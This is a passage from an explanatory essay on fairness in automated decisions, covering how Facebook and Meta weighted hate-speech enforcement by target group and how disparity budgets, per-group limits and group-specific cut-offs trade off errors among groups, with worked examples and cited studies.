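Weighting severity by target requires evidence that the same words do more harm to some people than to others. If only the wording mattered, Facebook could rank kinds of attack, with slurs above insults, and ignore who was being attacked. The ten worst posts can't show how much the target mattered because they also differed in wording. NBC News reported that, in Facebook's research, users were more upset by attacks on marginalised groups than by attacks on white people or men, even when the language was of the same type. This is some evidence of greater harm, though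 it measures how upset users are rather than what happens to the targets. It also leaves open whether surveys should set the weights at all.

The software also tended to mistakenly delete posts by people describing racism, because they often had to mention white people. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, learned to write "wipipo" instead of "white people". In 2019, auditors commissioned by Facebook found that it was removing too many posts in which people spoke out about discrimination. So a rule that protected white people from insults disadvantaged Black users, apart from any attacks on Black people that it missed.

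### Five groups up or three groups down

In December 2019 the researchers were ready to propose that the software automatically delete only the worst attacks on five groups: people who are Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or of more than one race. Facebook would still delete direct threats of violence against anyone, and users could still report other posts to human reviewers. Executives rejected the main part of the plan in February 2020. Later that year the company instead stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. The table shows which groups automatic deletion would protect under each arrangement.

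| Target of a hateful post | Before the change | Researchers' plan | Adopted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or multiracial people | Yes | Yes, for the worst attacks | Yes |
| Women, Mexicans | Yes | No | Yes |
| White people, men, Americans | Yes | No | No, for contemptuous comments |

The two versions of the project thus differed in how they treated women and Mexicans, but not in how they treated white people, men and Americans. Three people familiar with the decision told Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg that executives thought the plan protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. A document prepared for Joel Kaplan, the vice-president for global public policy, also warned that "conservative partners" might object, since some of them regarded hate towards trans people as an expression of opinion. Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, instead said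 that the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of "statements of inferiority about women or expressions of contempt about multiracial people".

The mention of multiracial people is odd, because they were one of the five groups. They were probably mentioned because the plan covered only the worst attacks on each group, so the software would have stopped deleting milder contempt even when it targeted those groups. The point about women is more straightforward, because a plan meant to correct the software's excessive attention to insults against white men would have given women no more automatic protection from contempt than men. That objection holds whether or not the executives were mainly worried about conservatives.

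The plan would also have ranked disadvantaged groups against one another. A Muslim woman would have had automatic protection from the worst attacks on her religion but not from attacks on her sex. The survey gave little support for this particular choice of groups, because the ten worst posts included one about women and one about Mexicans, while the results show no such post about multiracial people.

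Helping five groups may not have required dropping everyone else. In principle, the software could have learned to find more attacks on Black people while still deleting attacks on women. The researchers intended to add other vulnerable groups once they had retrained it, so their ranking was an order of work rather than a permanent judgement about whose suffering mattered more. But women would have had less protection in the meantime, and the plan had no date for adding other groups.

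The version that Facebook adopted only required executives to agree that attacks on white people, men and Americans had the lowest priority for automatic deletion, without deciding whether women should come before Muslims. People who doubt that all oppressions can be ranked could still accept a partial ordering like this. Engineers also scored types of attack by perceived harm, so "Gay people are disgusting" had a higher priority for removal than "Men are pigs".

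Facebook's written rule still treated all groups alike, but its enforcement now ranked them. Insults to white people still counted as hate speech, and users could report them, but the software no longer deleted them automatically. This first phase reduced deletions by roughly 10,000 posts a day. It probably helped people whose posts had been deleted for discussing racism. But giving insults to three groups lower priority does not in itself remove any more attacks on Black people, and several Black users told Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly that things seemed to be getting worse.

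### After January 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules and renamed hate speech "hateful conduct". The new policy permits users to call gay people mentally ill (Fortune, 2025). It bans insults about mental illness except those "based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious debate about "transgenderism and homosexuality". On paper, users may also call straight people mentally ill. But the exception does not extend to race or religion, so gender and sexual orientation have less protection than the other traits. LGBTQ people, whom the researchers had wanted among the first five groups, now have less protection from this insult than Muslims do.

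Other parts of the current policy favour named groups. The most serious tier of attacks includes stereotypes historically linked to intimidation or violence, such as claims that Jewish people control the media, references to Dalits as menial labourers, and comparisons of Black people to farm equipment. An earlier version also listed comparisons of women to household objects and references to transgender people as "it", but the current one does not. The policy still protects migrants and refugees only from the most severe attacks. It now treats age as protected whenever a post mentions it together with another protected characteristic, so it covers Black children.

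How to treat subsets of a group is again in dispute, because the policy exempts attacks on less than half of a group. In September 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, ruled on a fake video of a Scottish councillor saying that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women" (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). Meta had left the video up because it thought the accusation was about only some refugees. The Board's majority thought the accusation was about refugees as a whole and ordered the video's removal, while a minority thought the target was the politician's supposed views.

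Meta also cut back its automatic searches for hateful posts and now relies mainly on user reports. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent posts, as Information Age reported. Removals on Facebook fell 79%, from 5.8 million items in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, told an Australian royal commission in July 2026 that he did not know why. Narrower rules, less searching and fewer hateful posts could each have contributed.

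A system that relies on user reports also weights groups implicitly. It gives more protection to a group whose members see and report attacks on them than to one whose attackers post where nobody objects. Even a reported post may not get human review. Two people reported the video of the councillor, but Meta's systems did not give it enough priority for a human to look at it.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook are correct and that the prevalence of violating content stayed steady in most areas in the first half of 2026. Yet *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. Both findings can be true because Meta counts only content that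 breaks its current rules. For example, a post calling gay people mentally ill would have counted in 2024 but no longer does.

Meta's figures don't show which groups lost most from the changes. Good told the commission that the company doesn't track which groups hateful conduct targets, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*. Facebook had told its civil-rights auditors much the same, although its researchers were sorting posts by target for the "worst of the worst" project. Meta could sort posts this way again, using one sample from before January 2025 and one from after.

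## One budget for all disparities

If Meta went back to sorting hateful posts by the group they target, it would have a figure for each group but would still have to decide whether the figures were acceptable together. An aggregate disparity budget settles this by combining every group's disparity into one number and capping it. The formula for combining them matters at least as much as the cap, because it determines how much a gain for one group can offset a loss for another.

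Suppose the welfare office is choosing between two new systems. Its applicants belong to four groups, W, X, Y and Z, and the office has set a benchmark error rate of 5% for every group. A group's excess error is how far its error rate is above that benchmark, in percentage points. System 1 gets 25% of group Z's cases wrong, so Z's excess error under that system is 20.

| Group | Share of applicants | Excess error, system 1 | Excess error, system 2 |
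|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| X | 30% | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 15% | 4 | 8 |
| Z | 5% | 20 | 8 |

System 1 is better for W, X and Y, who make up 95% of the applicants, and far worse for Z.

### Six formulas and their exchange rates

In the next table, *v* is a group's excess error, *s* its share of the applicants, *w* a weight the office chooses, and *K* the number of groups. A lower result is better.

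| Measure | Formula | System 1 | System 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Σ*v* / *K* | 7.25 | 6.5 | System 2 |
| Population-weighted mean | Σ(*s* × *v*) | 3.5 | 5.4 | System 1 |
| Largest gap | max *v* | 20 | 8 | System 2 |
| Max-min ratio | max *v* / min *v* | 10 | 2 | System 2 |
| Variance | Σ(*v* − mean)² / (*K* − 1) | 72.9 | 3.7 | System 2 |
| Sum with chosen weights (Y counts three times) | Σ(*w* × *v*) / Σ*w* | 6.17 | 7.0 | System 1 |

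Under the plain mean, a point gained by any group offsets a point lost by any other. Replacing system 2 with system 1 lowers the error rates of W, X and Y by two, three and four points, nine in all, but raises Z's by twelve, so the mean gets worse. Under the population-weighted mean, one fewer error in any group offsets one more in any other. Among 10,000 applicants, system 1 makes 250 fewer errors than system 2 in the three larger groups and 60 more in Z, so this mean improves. Because W is ten times the size of Z, a gain of a tenth of a point for W offsets a one-point loss for Z.

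Measuring disparity by the largest gap allows no exchange between groups. While Z is the worst-off group, no gain for the other three can make up for even a slight loss to Z, and changes in their gaps don't affect the measure until one of them becomes the worst off. Capping the largest gap at 10 points amounts to capping every group's gap at 10 points.

The ratio and the variance measure how far apart the groups are, so they can improve when a group's excess error rises. If system 1's excess error for W rose from 2 to 3, the ratio would fall from 10 to 6.7, the same improvement as cutting Z's excess error to 13.3. The measures can also worsen when a disadvantaged group's excess error falls. If system 1's excess error for Y fell from 4 to 2, the variance would rise from 72.9 to 78.3, because Y was already doing better than average. A system with an excess error of 20 for all four groups would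 get the best possible scores, a ratio of 1 and a variance of 0.

A method for reducing disparities can narrow gaps by making a model worse for nearly everyone, which philosophers call levelling down. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found this on American census data with one of the methods tested, which gives each group its own cut-off to equalise error rates. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives equal weight to true positives and true negatives, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served group.

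### Ratios of what?

Measuring a disparity between two groups requires choosing between a difference and a ratio. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) give the example of false positive rates of 2% for Black defendants and 1% for white defendants. The difference is only one percentage point, but Black defendants face twice the risk of a false positive. The paper recommends the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference, partly because a cap on the ratio also limits the difference, but not vice versa. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues also asked five sets of researchers why their work had used the difference, and all five said that earlier papers had used it.

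The recommendation is reasonable for rare errors, but a ratio hides the size of the gap. Rates of 2% and 1% have the same ratio as 40% and 20%, although the second pair involves 20 extra errors per hundred people instead of one. The ratio also depends on which measure the auditor uses. Under system 1, the ratio between Z and W is 10 for excess errors, 3.6 for error rates (25% and 7%), and 1.24 for accuracies (75% and 93%).

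The best-known cap on a ratio is the American four-fifths rule for employment. Foulds and Pan explain in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* that enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the office applied the 80% threshold to accuracy, system 1 would pass, since 75 is 80.6% of 93. But an applicant in Z would still be more than three times as likely as one in W to get a wrong decision.

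### A dial between the mean and the maximum

The plain mean and the largest gap are two settings of one formula, the generalised mean, which Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, use to organise the many measures in language-technology research:

(mean of *v*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

With *p* = 1 this is the plain mean. As *p* grows, the largest values count for more, and in the limit only the largest one matters. Raising *p* is therefore a way of giving priority to the worse off that is separate from the weights. If the office weights groups by population, it will prefer system 1 for *p* from 1 to about 2.2 and system 2 above that. Two board members who agree that every applicant counts equally can still disagree about which system to buy because they choose different values of *p*.

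When higher values are better, as with accuracy, a negative *p* has the same effect. A public competition to build detectors of toxic comments used *p* = −5. If three groups score 0.9 and a fourth scores 0.5, their plain mean is 0.8, but their mean at *p* = −5 is about 0.64, much closer to the worst group's score.

Han and colleagues point out that the plain mean "implicitly assigns equal importance to each individual group". They ask researchers to report which formula they used, why they chose it, and the size of each group. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes to measure the conflict between formulas by rescaling two measures from 0 to 1 and averaging the gap between them across the groups. A high result would show that the office's choice of measure matters, but not which measure it should use.

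### Extra weight for Y, paid for by Z

In the sum with chosen weights, Y counts three times. The office might have picked that weight because its officials treated Y's members with suspicion for decades. Y benefits as intended, since its excess error under system 1 is 4 instead of 8. But W and X, the two largest groups, also benefit even though they received no extra weight, while the excess error for Z, the smallest group, is 20 instead of 8.

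Even a modest weight can do this, since the preferred system changes from 2 to 1 once Y's weight passes 1.75. The board may find the result tolerable if Z consists of prosperous consultants, but if Z consists of recently arrived refugees, it is hard to see why a debt to Y should fall on them. The office can prevent this by raising Z's weight as well. If Y's weight is 3, any weight above about 1.42 for Z makes system 2 preferred again. Giving extra weight to whichever group is worst off would also favour system 2, because Z is the worst-off group under system 1.

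The example is contrived in that a real office might find a third system that served both Y and Z well. Still, raising one group's weight lowers the relative weight of every group left at 1. Anyone who does this needs to check those groups too, and won't learn that from the combined score.

### Averages of averages

Operators often compare groups on one attribute at a time and then average the results. Suppose the migrant applicants are groups Y and Z, and the disabled applicants are groups X and Z, so Z consists of disabled migrants. Under system 1, migrants have an average excess error of 8 and everyone else 2.4, a gap of 5.6 points. The gap between disabled and other applicants is 3.0. The average of these two gaps is 4.3, which doesn't show that disabled migrants have an excess error of 20, because their results are averaged with those of other migrants and other disabled people.

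Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, found the same effect in a simulation of a medical risk score. They steadily raised the rate at which the score missed sick patients in the smallest intersectional group. An average of single-attribute gaps understated the increase because it gave less weight to the smallest groups. An average over all pairs of intersectional groups reflected the increase more closely.

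They acknowledge that even that average has a weakness. When one group does very badly and the differences among the rest are small, those small differences pull the average down, and more so as the number of groups grows. The plain mean has the same problem. If one group has an excess error of 20 and the others have 2 each, the mean is 6.5 with four groups but only 2.45 with 40.

Averaging across attributes also sets weights that may be unintended. *HALF* (2025), a benchmark for the fairness of language models, includes a test on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each of three attributes (state, gender and age), the test measures how widely performance varies between groups, then averages the three results equally. Under such a rule, an attribute with two groups counts as much as one with twenty, so a group has more influence on the final score if its attribute has few categories.

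### Small groups make disparities look larger

The calculations so far treated every error rate as exact, but an auditor has only a sample. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the common summary measures overstate disparity when error rates are estimated from samples, especially when groups are small. This held for all six measures it examined, including the variance, the max-min ratio and the average gap.

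Suppose a system is right for exactly 80% of every group. In a sample, one group may come out at 77% and another at 84% by chance. Chance errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall accuracy. They don't cancel in a measure of disparity, which counts a distance from the average as positive whether the group is above it or below. For the variance, Lum and colleagues give the size of the exaggeration:

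expected measured variance = true variance + average of σ²

σ is a group's standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its measured accuracy. For a group of *n* people with measured accuracy *m*, σ² is about *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*, so a group a tenth of the size with the same accuracy adds ten times as much.

This distorts comparisons between attributes. Suppose 5,000 people test a system that is right 80% of the time for every age and language group, and the auditor sorts them into ten age bands of 500 and also into 100 languages of 50. Chance alone will put the measured accuracy of the best and worst age bands about 5.5 points apart, and that of the best and worst languages about 28 points apart. Under a cap of 10 points, the system would probably pass on age and fail on language, although it serves everybody equally well. An office that repaired the largest measured disparity first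 would spend its money on language only because the auditor had divided language into more categories.

Lum and colleagues note that exaggeration grows with the number of categories when people are divided evenly among them, but that an attribute with a few groups of very unequal size may have more exaggerated disparities than one with many equal groups.

Their correction for the variance, which statisticians have known since 1954, is to subtract the average σ² from the measured variance and report zero if the result is negative. A range of uncertainty needs a second correction, because the usual method, bootstrapping, resamples the original sample and so adds chance error a second time. In their simulations of groups with equal accuracy, bootstrapped 95% ranges for the once-corrected variance never contained the true value in 1,000 runs. With the second correction, more than 99% of the ranges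 contained it.

They then predicted incomes in a well-known set of American census records. With the uncorrected variance, the results indicated clear racial and age disparities in the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified. With the corrections, they could no longer rule out that the rates were equal across groups. This doesn't prove equal treatment, since the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

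The largest gap has no equally simple correction, and chance can even decide which group it belongs to. In Tomar's experiments, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed in 58% of comparisons between audits that differed only in the random starting point and the rows it selected. A rule that gives all the weight to the worst-off group may therefore give it to a different group every time someone repeats the audit. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a study of image classifiers, suggests averaging the few worst groups instead. In its tests with many groups, choosing models by the average of the three worst almost always gave fairer results.

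### What the software calculates

Two open-source toolkits make these measures easy to compute. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, reports the largest difference between groups, the smallest ratio, and the lowest and highest group results. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* recommends reporting the worst group's performance when the aim is a minimum quality of service for everyone, as in speech recognition. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* urges users to print the number of people in each group, because some combinations may contain very few people.

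The advice matters because very small groups can change the result. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used version 0.13.0 to test whether separate cut-offs for each group reduce disparities. The cut-offs reduced the disparity in nine of the 14 cases where it was initially large. Each of the other five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the cut-offs on data held back from the model's training. A minimum size makes the result steadier but gives the excluded groups no weight. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* warns about chance error and offers bootstrapping, which doesn't remove the upward bias by itself.

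piwheels' *fairlearn* page lists version 0.14.0, from 7 June 2026, as the newest release, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for 0.15.0. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) changes more slowly. Its version 0.6.1 dates from 8 April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* page, and was still the latest on PyPI, the main directory of Python software, in October 2026.

For many of its measures, AIF360 requires the user to name a privileged group. The example in its *Getting Started* guide uses white people, and the software compares them with everyone else. This is a ranking of a sort, since it divides people in advance into those who might be favoured and those who might be wronged. It also merges all the other groups. If the office named W as the privileged group, the average excess error of X, Y and Z together would be 3.0 points above W's under system 1 and 2.8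 points above under system 2. The two systems would look almost the same, although Z's own gap from W is 18 points under one and 4 under the other.

### Is a budget a good idea?

A budget lets the operator start with the improvement that reduces error most for the effort. Suppose a month of engineering could take four points off Y's excess error or one point off Z's. With a cap on the plain mean, the office would work on Y, because that would lower the mean four times as much. If it had instead promised to keep every group's excess error below 5 points, neither system would meet the promise, and the office could not use the promise to choose between them in the meantime. Under a budget, it can always compare two systems, because each is scored with a single number.

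Young objected to ranking oppressions on the grounds that no common scale exists for harms of different kinds, but a budget assumes one. That assumption is fairly harmless when every group suffers the same thing, such as a pointless check. It is much less so when one score combines pointless checks with wrongly stopped benefits. The board also has to justify its choice of formula, and it can't do that by appealing to the budget.

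Supporters can fairly reply that a formula at least opens the trade-off to debate. If the office publishes a weight of 3 for Y and 1 for Z, members of Z know what to object to. An official who relies on judgement may apply the same weights without stating them. But the formula has this advantage only if its weights are published in a form readers recognise, and few readers will recognise that "the average disparity" also assigns weights.

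The most serious objection is that one group can bear nearly the whole loss without anyone noticing. Suppose the office caps the population-weighted mean at 5. System 1 scores 3.5. If nothing changed for W, X and Y, Z's excess error could rise from 20 to 50 points before the system reached the cap. The plain mean protects small groups better, but not when there are many groups. If 39 of 40 groups had an excess error of 2, the system could get every member of the last group wrong and still meet a cap of 5.

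Some budgets limit the number of people affected rather than their total losses. Himmelreich and colleagues discuss a definition under which a system is fair if less than a set share of the population faces more than a set amount of discrimination. If the office tolerated more than 10 points of excess error for up to 6% of applicants, system 1 would pass, and it would still pass if Z's excess error were 90 points. Himmelreich and colleagues object that such a rule enforces equality for most people but not for the rest.

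A total below the cap also means little if chance could have put it there. Cozzi, Perotti and colleagues (2025) call the usual practice of comparing one estimate with a fixed threshold "statistically brittle", because it ignores sampling error and treats small groups the same as large ones. A cautious office could require the whole uncertainty range to lie below the cap, but that has the same drawback as the pessimist's test when groups are small.

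The easiest safeguard is to publish each group's result and size next to the total. In 2022, Lum and colleagues described Google's Fairness Indicators as showing only the separate results, as bars or a table, and leaving the user to combine them. Separate results are hard to read when there are dozens of groups and several systems to compare, which is why people want a single number, but four groups fit in one small table. An office that published only the totals, 3.5 and 5.4, would appear to have chosen the fairer system, and nobody in group Z could tell from those figures that the chosen system gets a quarter of their applications wrong.

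## Separate limits and separate cut-offs for each group

Under a budget, gains for three groups can pay for a severe loss to group Z. A per-group limit rules this out by capping each group's disparity separately. The welfare office then has to find the system with the lowest total error for which

*v* ≤ *L* in every group

where *v* is a group's excess error and *L* is the limit the office has set for that group. The limits can be the same for everyone, but they don't have to be.

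System 1's error rates for W, X, Y and Z exceed the 5% benchmark by 2, 3, 4 and 20 points, and system 2's exceed it by 4, 6, 8 and 8. Overall, system 1 gets 8.5% of cases wrong and system 2 gets 10.4%. Under a common limit of 10 excess points, system 1 fails because of Z and system 2 passes, even though system 2 makes 190 more errors per 10,000 applicants. If the office then tightens Y's limit to 5 points to make amends for officials' past suspicion, system 2 fails because of Y. System 1 still fails because of Z, so the office has no system it may use.

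The office could draw lots for each application to decide which system handles it. Sending more applications to system 1 helps Y and hurts Z. Z stays within 10 points only if system 1 handles at most a sixth of the applications, and Y stays within 5 only if it handles at least three-quarters. So the office has to buy a better system, raise Y's limit to about 7.3, raise Z's to 17, or raise both by smaller amounts. Once the board can't meet both limits, it has to rank Y against Z, which separate limits had seemed to make unnecessary.

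### The weight inside a limit

Suppose the office goes back to a limit of 10 points for every group and is willing to draw lots. Its best option is to send a sixth of the applications to system 1, which puts Z exactly at its limit and total error at 10.08%. If the office tightened Z's limit to 9 points, it could send only a twelfth to system 1, and total error would rise to 10.24%. The Lagrange multiplier of Z's limit is the rate of this increase, about 0.16 points of total error for each point the limit is tightened. The other groups are well within their limits, so tightening those limits slightly would not raise total error, and their multipliers are zero.

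Among 10,000 applicants, tightening Z's limit by a point prevents five errors in Z and causes about 21 in the other groups, so the multiplier implies that an error in Z counts roughly 4.2 times as much as an error elsewhere. If the office dropped the limit and minimised total error with that weight on Z, the two systems would tie, and so would every mix of them, including the one chosen under the limit.

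This holds generally if the problem is convex and some option meets every limit with room to spare. The solution under the limits then also optimizes a weighted sum, with the multipliers as the extra weights. Convex means, roughly, that the office can achieve any result between two available ones, which it can do by drawing lots. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) similarly prove that, for two groups, simple weights on each group's accuracy and on the gap between the groups are enough to find every best trade-off.

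Without convexity, a limit may have no matching weight. If the office refuses to draw lots between systems, and a third system puts Z at 10 points with a total error of 10.2%, that system is the best choice under the limit. But no extra weight on Z would select it, because system 1 comes out best at low weights and system 2 at high ones.

Limits and weights also behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose an upgrade to system 1 cuts W's excess error from 2 points to 1. With Z's weight fixed at 4.2, the office would send every application to system 1, and Z's excess error would rise to 20. With the limit, Z's excess error would stay at 10 and the implied weight would rise to 5. The limit protects Z, but it doesn't show how heavily Z's errors are weighted against W's. If a very tight limit implied a weight of 50, members of W would have a reasonable complaint, but they could make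 it only if the office published the multipliers along with the limits.

### Levelling down and levelling up

A limit on each group's error allows the groups' errors to differ, whereas levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served groups, can satisfy a constraint that requires equal errors. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down when it helps nobody, but they distinguish this from a loss that is needed to improve things for a disadvantaged group. If a screening model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, making it miss more cancers in the first group would equalize the rates without helping any patient in the second.

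Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern, contributes to stigma and wastes a chance to reduce long-standing inequalities. They propose minimum rate constraints instead, such as a rule that the model must find at least 85% of cancers in every group. The hospital would then have to level up the second group and could leave the first group's rate unchanged.

Levelling up can also do harm, because the quickest way to find more cancers in the second group is usually to lower its cut-off, which sends more healthy people for tests. A model that flags everybody finds every cancer, so a minimum share of cancers found needs to be paired with a limit on the share of healthy people flagged. Better data would ease the trade-off, but small groups often have little data. *OxEnsemble* (2025) trains several models that vote, and requires each to find a minimum share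 of real cases in every group. If three models each find 60% of cases and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote finds about 65%. If each finds 40%, the vote finds only 35%. The paper proves that 50% is the dividing line when mistakes are independent, but models trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes.

Minimax training minimises the highest group error, so it needs no target. A common method is to raise the training weight of the group with the highest error, retrain, and repeat. Like the largest-gap measure, minimax favours system 2. It works badly when one group's records are so poor that no model could get that group's excess error below 20 points. A model that gives every other group an excess error of 2 points then scores no better than one that gives them 19.

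Sometimes there isn't enough for everyone to reach a minimum standard. Hertweck and colleagues imagine ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, with only 40 units available. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Maximin, applied to units, also leads to equal shares, because the worst-off person then gets four units instead of none. A minimum standard of five units sets the right portion but doesn't determine which eight people should get it.

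Liang and colleagues examine whether fairness could ever justify making every group worse off. They consider a designer who wants lower errors in two groups, Red and Blue, and a smaller gap between them, though they don't endorse that view. If each group has lower errors than the other under the algorithm that suits it best, then some algorithm between those two gives both groups equal errors. The designer can close the gap by trading one group's accuracy for the other's, so fairness never justifies a change that hurts both. But Red might have lower errors even under the algorithm that is best for Blue, perhaps because Red patients are richer and hospitals record rich patients' data more accurately. Closing the gap may then require making both groups worse off, and a designer who cares enough about equality could accept that. One of the two healthcare datasets they examined fit this second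 case.

Levelling down also occurs in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) studied a system that Meta introduced under a discrimination settlement. The system reduced disparities on the settlement's measures, but it raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. The settlement did not require total exposure to stay the same.

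Rules that target only the gap between groups are especially prone to leaving a group worse off. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) counts objections from candidates whom a system blocked but a harm-based rule would have let through. A penalty on the difference between groups narrowed the gap in 144 test settings, but in 137 of them it raised a group's level of objections. Another method, common contraction, never raised either group's level in 240 settings.

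### Two cut-offs, one true positive rate

To see how group-specific cut-offs work, suppose a lender scores 1,000 local and 1,000 migrant applicants by their chance of repaying, and the scores are accurate for both groups. Fewer migrants get a top score, partly because they have shorter credit records.

| Chance of repaying | Locals | Migrants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 240 |
| 80% | 80 | 200 |
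| 70% | 50 | 80 |
| 30% | 270 | 480 |

The lender has money for 1,120 loans. With a common cut-off of 75%, it lends to everyone in the top two rows. These loans go to 604 of the 720 locals who would repay, a true positive rate of 83.9%, but only 376 of the 576 migrants who would, or 65.3%. If the lender raises the locals' cut-off to 85% and lowers the migrants' to 65%, both rates become exactly 75%.

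The change alters decisions only for applicants near the cut-offs. Eighty locals with an 80% chance of repaying no longer get loans, and 80 migrants with a 70% chance now do. Borrowers repay 972 loans instead of 980, and 24 of the new borrowers default, which may harm them as well as the lender. A local whom the lender refused at 80% can object that it accepted a migrant at 70%. The lender's best reply is that, under the common cut-off, a migrant who would have repaid was less likely to get a loan than a local who would have repaid.

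A minimum standard would be less disruptive here. To guarantee each group a true positive rate of 70%, the lender needs to move only 39 loans from locals to migrants, drawing lots within the two affected rows. The locals' rate stays near 80%. Raising the migrants' rate to 83.9% without taking loans from locals would require 251 extra loans, 171 of them to people with only a 30% chance of repaying.

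### The early results

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a fairness criterion called equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. They tested it on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. With no fairness constraint, the most profitable policy used a different cut-off for each race. Using one cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, and equal selection rates 69.8%.

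Equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, earned 80.2%. One cut-off per group can't usually equalise both rates, so the lender needs two per group. It accepts everyone above the higher one and chooses at random among applicants between the two. It must also predict every group as poorly as the group it finds hardest to predict. Tomar says this is why equalised odds reduced accuracy for every group in the census experiments.

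Hardt and colleagues defended the loss of profit because it falls on the lender, which can reduce it by improving its predictions. Under a common cut-off, poor predictions harm the people the lender misjudges, who can't improve its model. The argument is good when the lender is a rich bank with room to lend more. It is weaker for the lender above, whose budget is fixed, because most of the harm falls on locals.

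Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) applied the same mathematics to pretrial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. If *p* is the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime, and *c* is the burden of a detention measured in crimes prevented, detention is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *c*, so the cut-off is the same for everyone. They proved that the best rule that equalizes detention rates, or false positive rates, across races generally needs a separate cut-off for each race.

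"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates the effects of separate cut-offs from records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, assuming that the court detains 30% of them. A single cut-off would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Its false positive rates, the shares detained among those who committed no later violent crime, would be 32% and 14%. Equalising the detention rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained would have been released under the single cut-off. Equalising the false positive rates instead would raise violent crime by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been released under the single cut-off.

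Corbett-Davies and colleagues saw a tension between separate cut-offs and holding everyone to the same standard. Two groups with the same cut-off and the same average risk can still have different detention and error rates, because those rates depend on how each group's risks are spread above and below the cut-off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that the usual parity definitions typically don't match social, economic or legal ideas of fairness. But a common standard is biased if the arrest records used to estimate risk are biased.

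The single cut-off is also best only because the calculation gives every detention the same cost *c*. If a court gave detentions in one group a higher cost, the best rule would have separate cut-offs even without a parity criterion. Suppose the welfare office uses a cut-off of 40% because it treats each check as 0.4 times as bad as an undetected error. If it then treats a check on someone in group A as 1.25 times as bad as other checks, A's cut-off becomes 50%. So weighting a named group and giving that group its own cut-off can be the same policy.

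A fixed number of places also implies a penalty for each place used. If a court may detain only a set number of people, the best rule is the same as one that assigns some penalty *c* to each detention, and the last person detained has exactly a *c* chance of reoffending. This *c* plays the same role as the multiplier on Z's limit.

### Hiding the attribute

Operators who don't want to use a person's group openly sometimes use it to train a model to reduce a disparity, then withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley tested this approach on invented hiring records in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). In the records, men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, women generally had longer hair, and past hiring had depended only on experience. The trained model nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long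 hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men because theirs was long.

Lipton and colleagues ran a second test on records of about 9,000 applicants to a graduate programme, to which they had added artificial discrimination against women. The hidden approach turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's. Open cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy as the hidden approach, and to about 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

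Open cut-offs do better because they change the closest decisions first. If a model gives one rejected woman a 48% chance of being a suitable student and another a 30% chance, admitting either one narrows the gap by the same amount. But admitting the first lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.04, compared with 0.4 for the second. An operator can also add a "do no harm" rule, so that no woman the original model would have admitted loses her place. Lipton and colleagues show that separate cut-offs remain the best method under this rule and when the total number of places is fixed.

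### More principles, and some odd cut-offs

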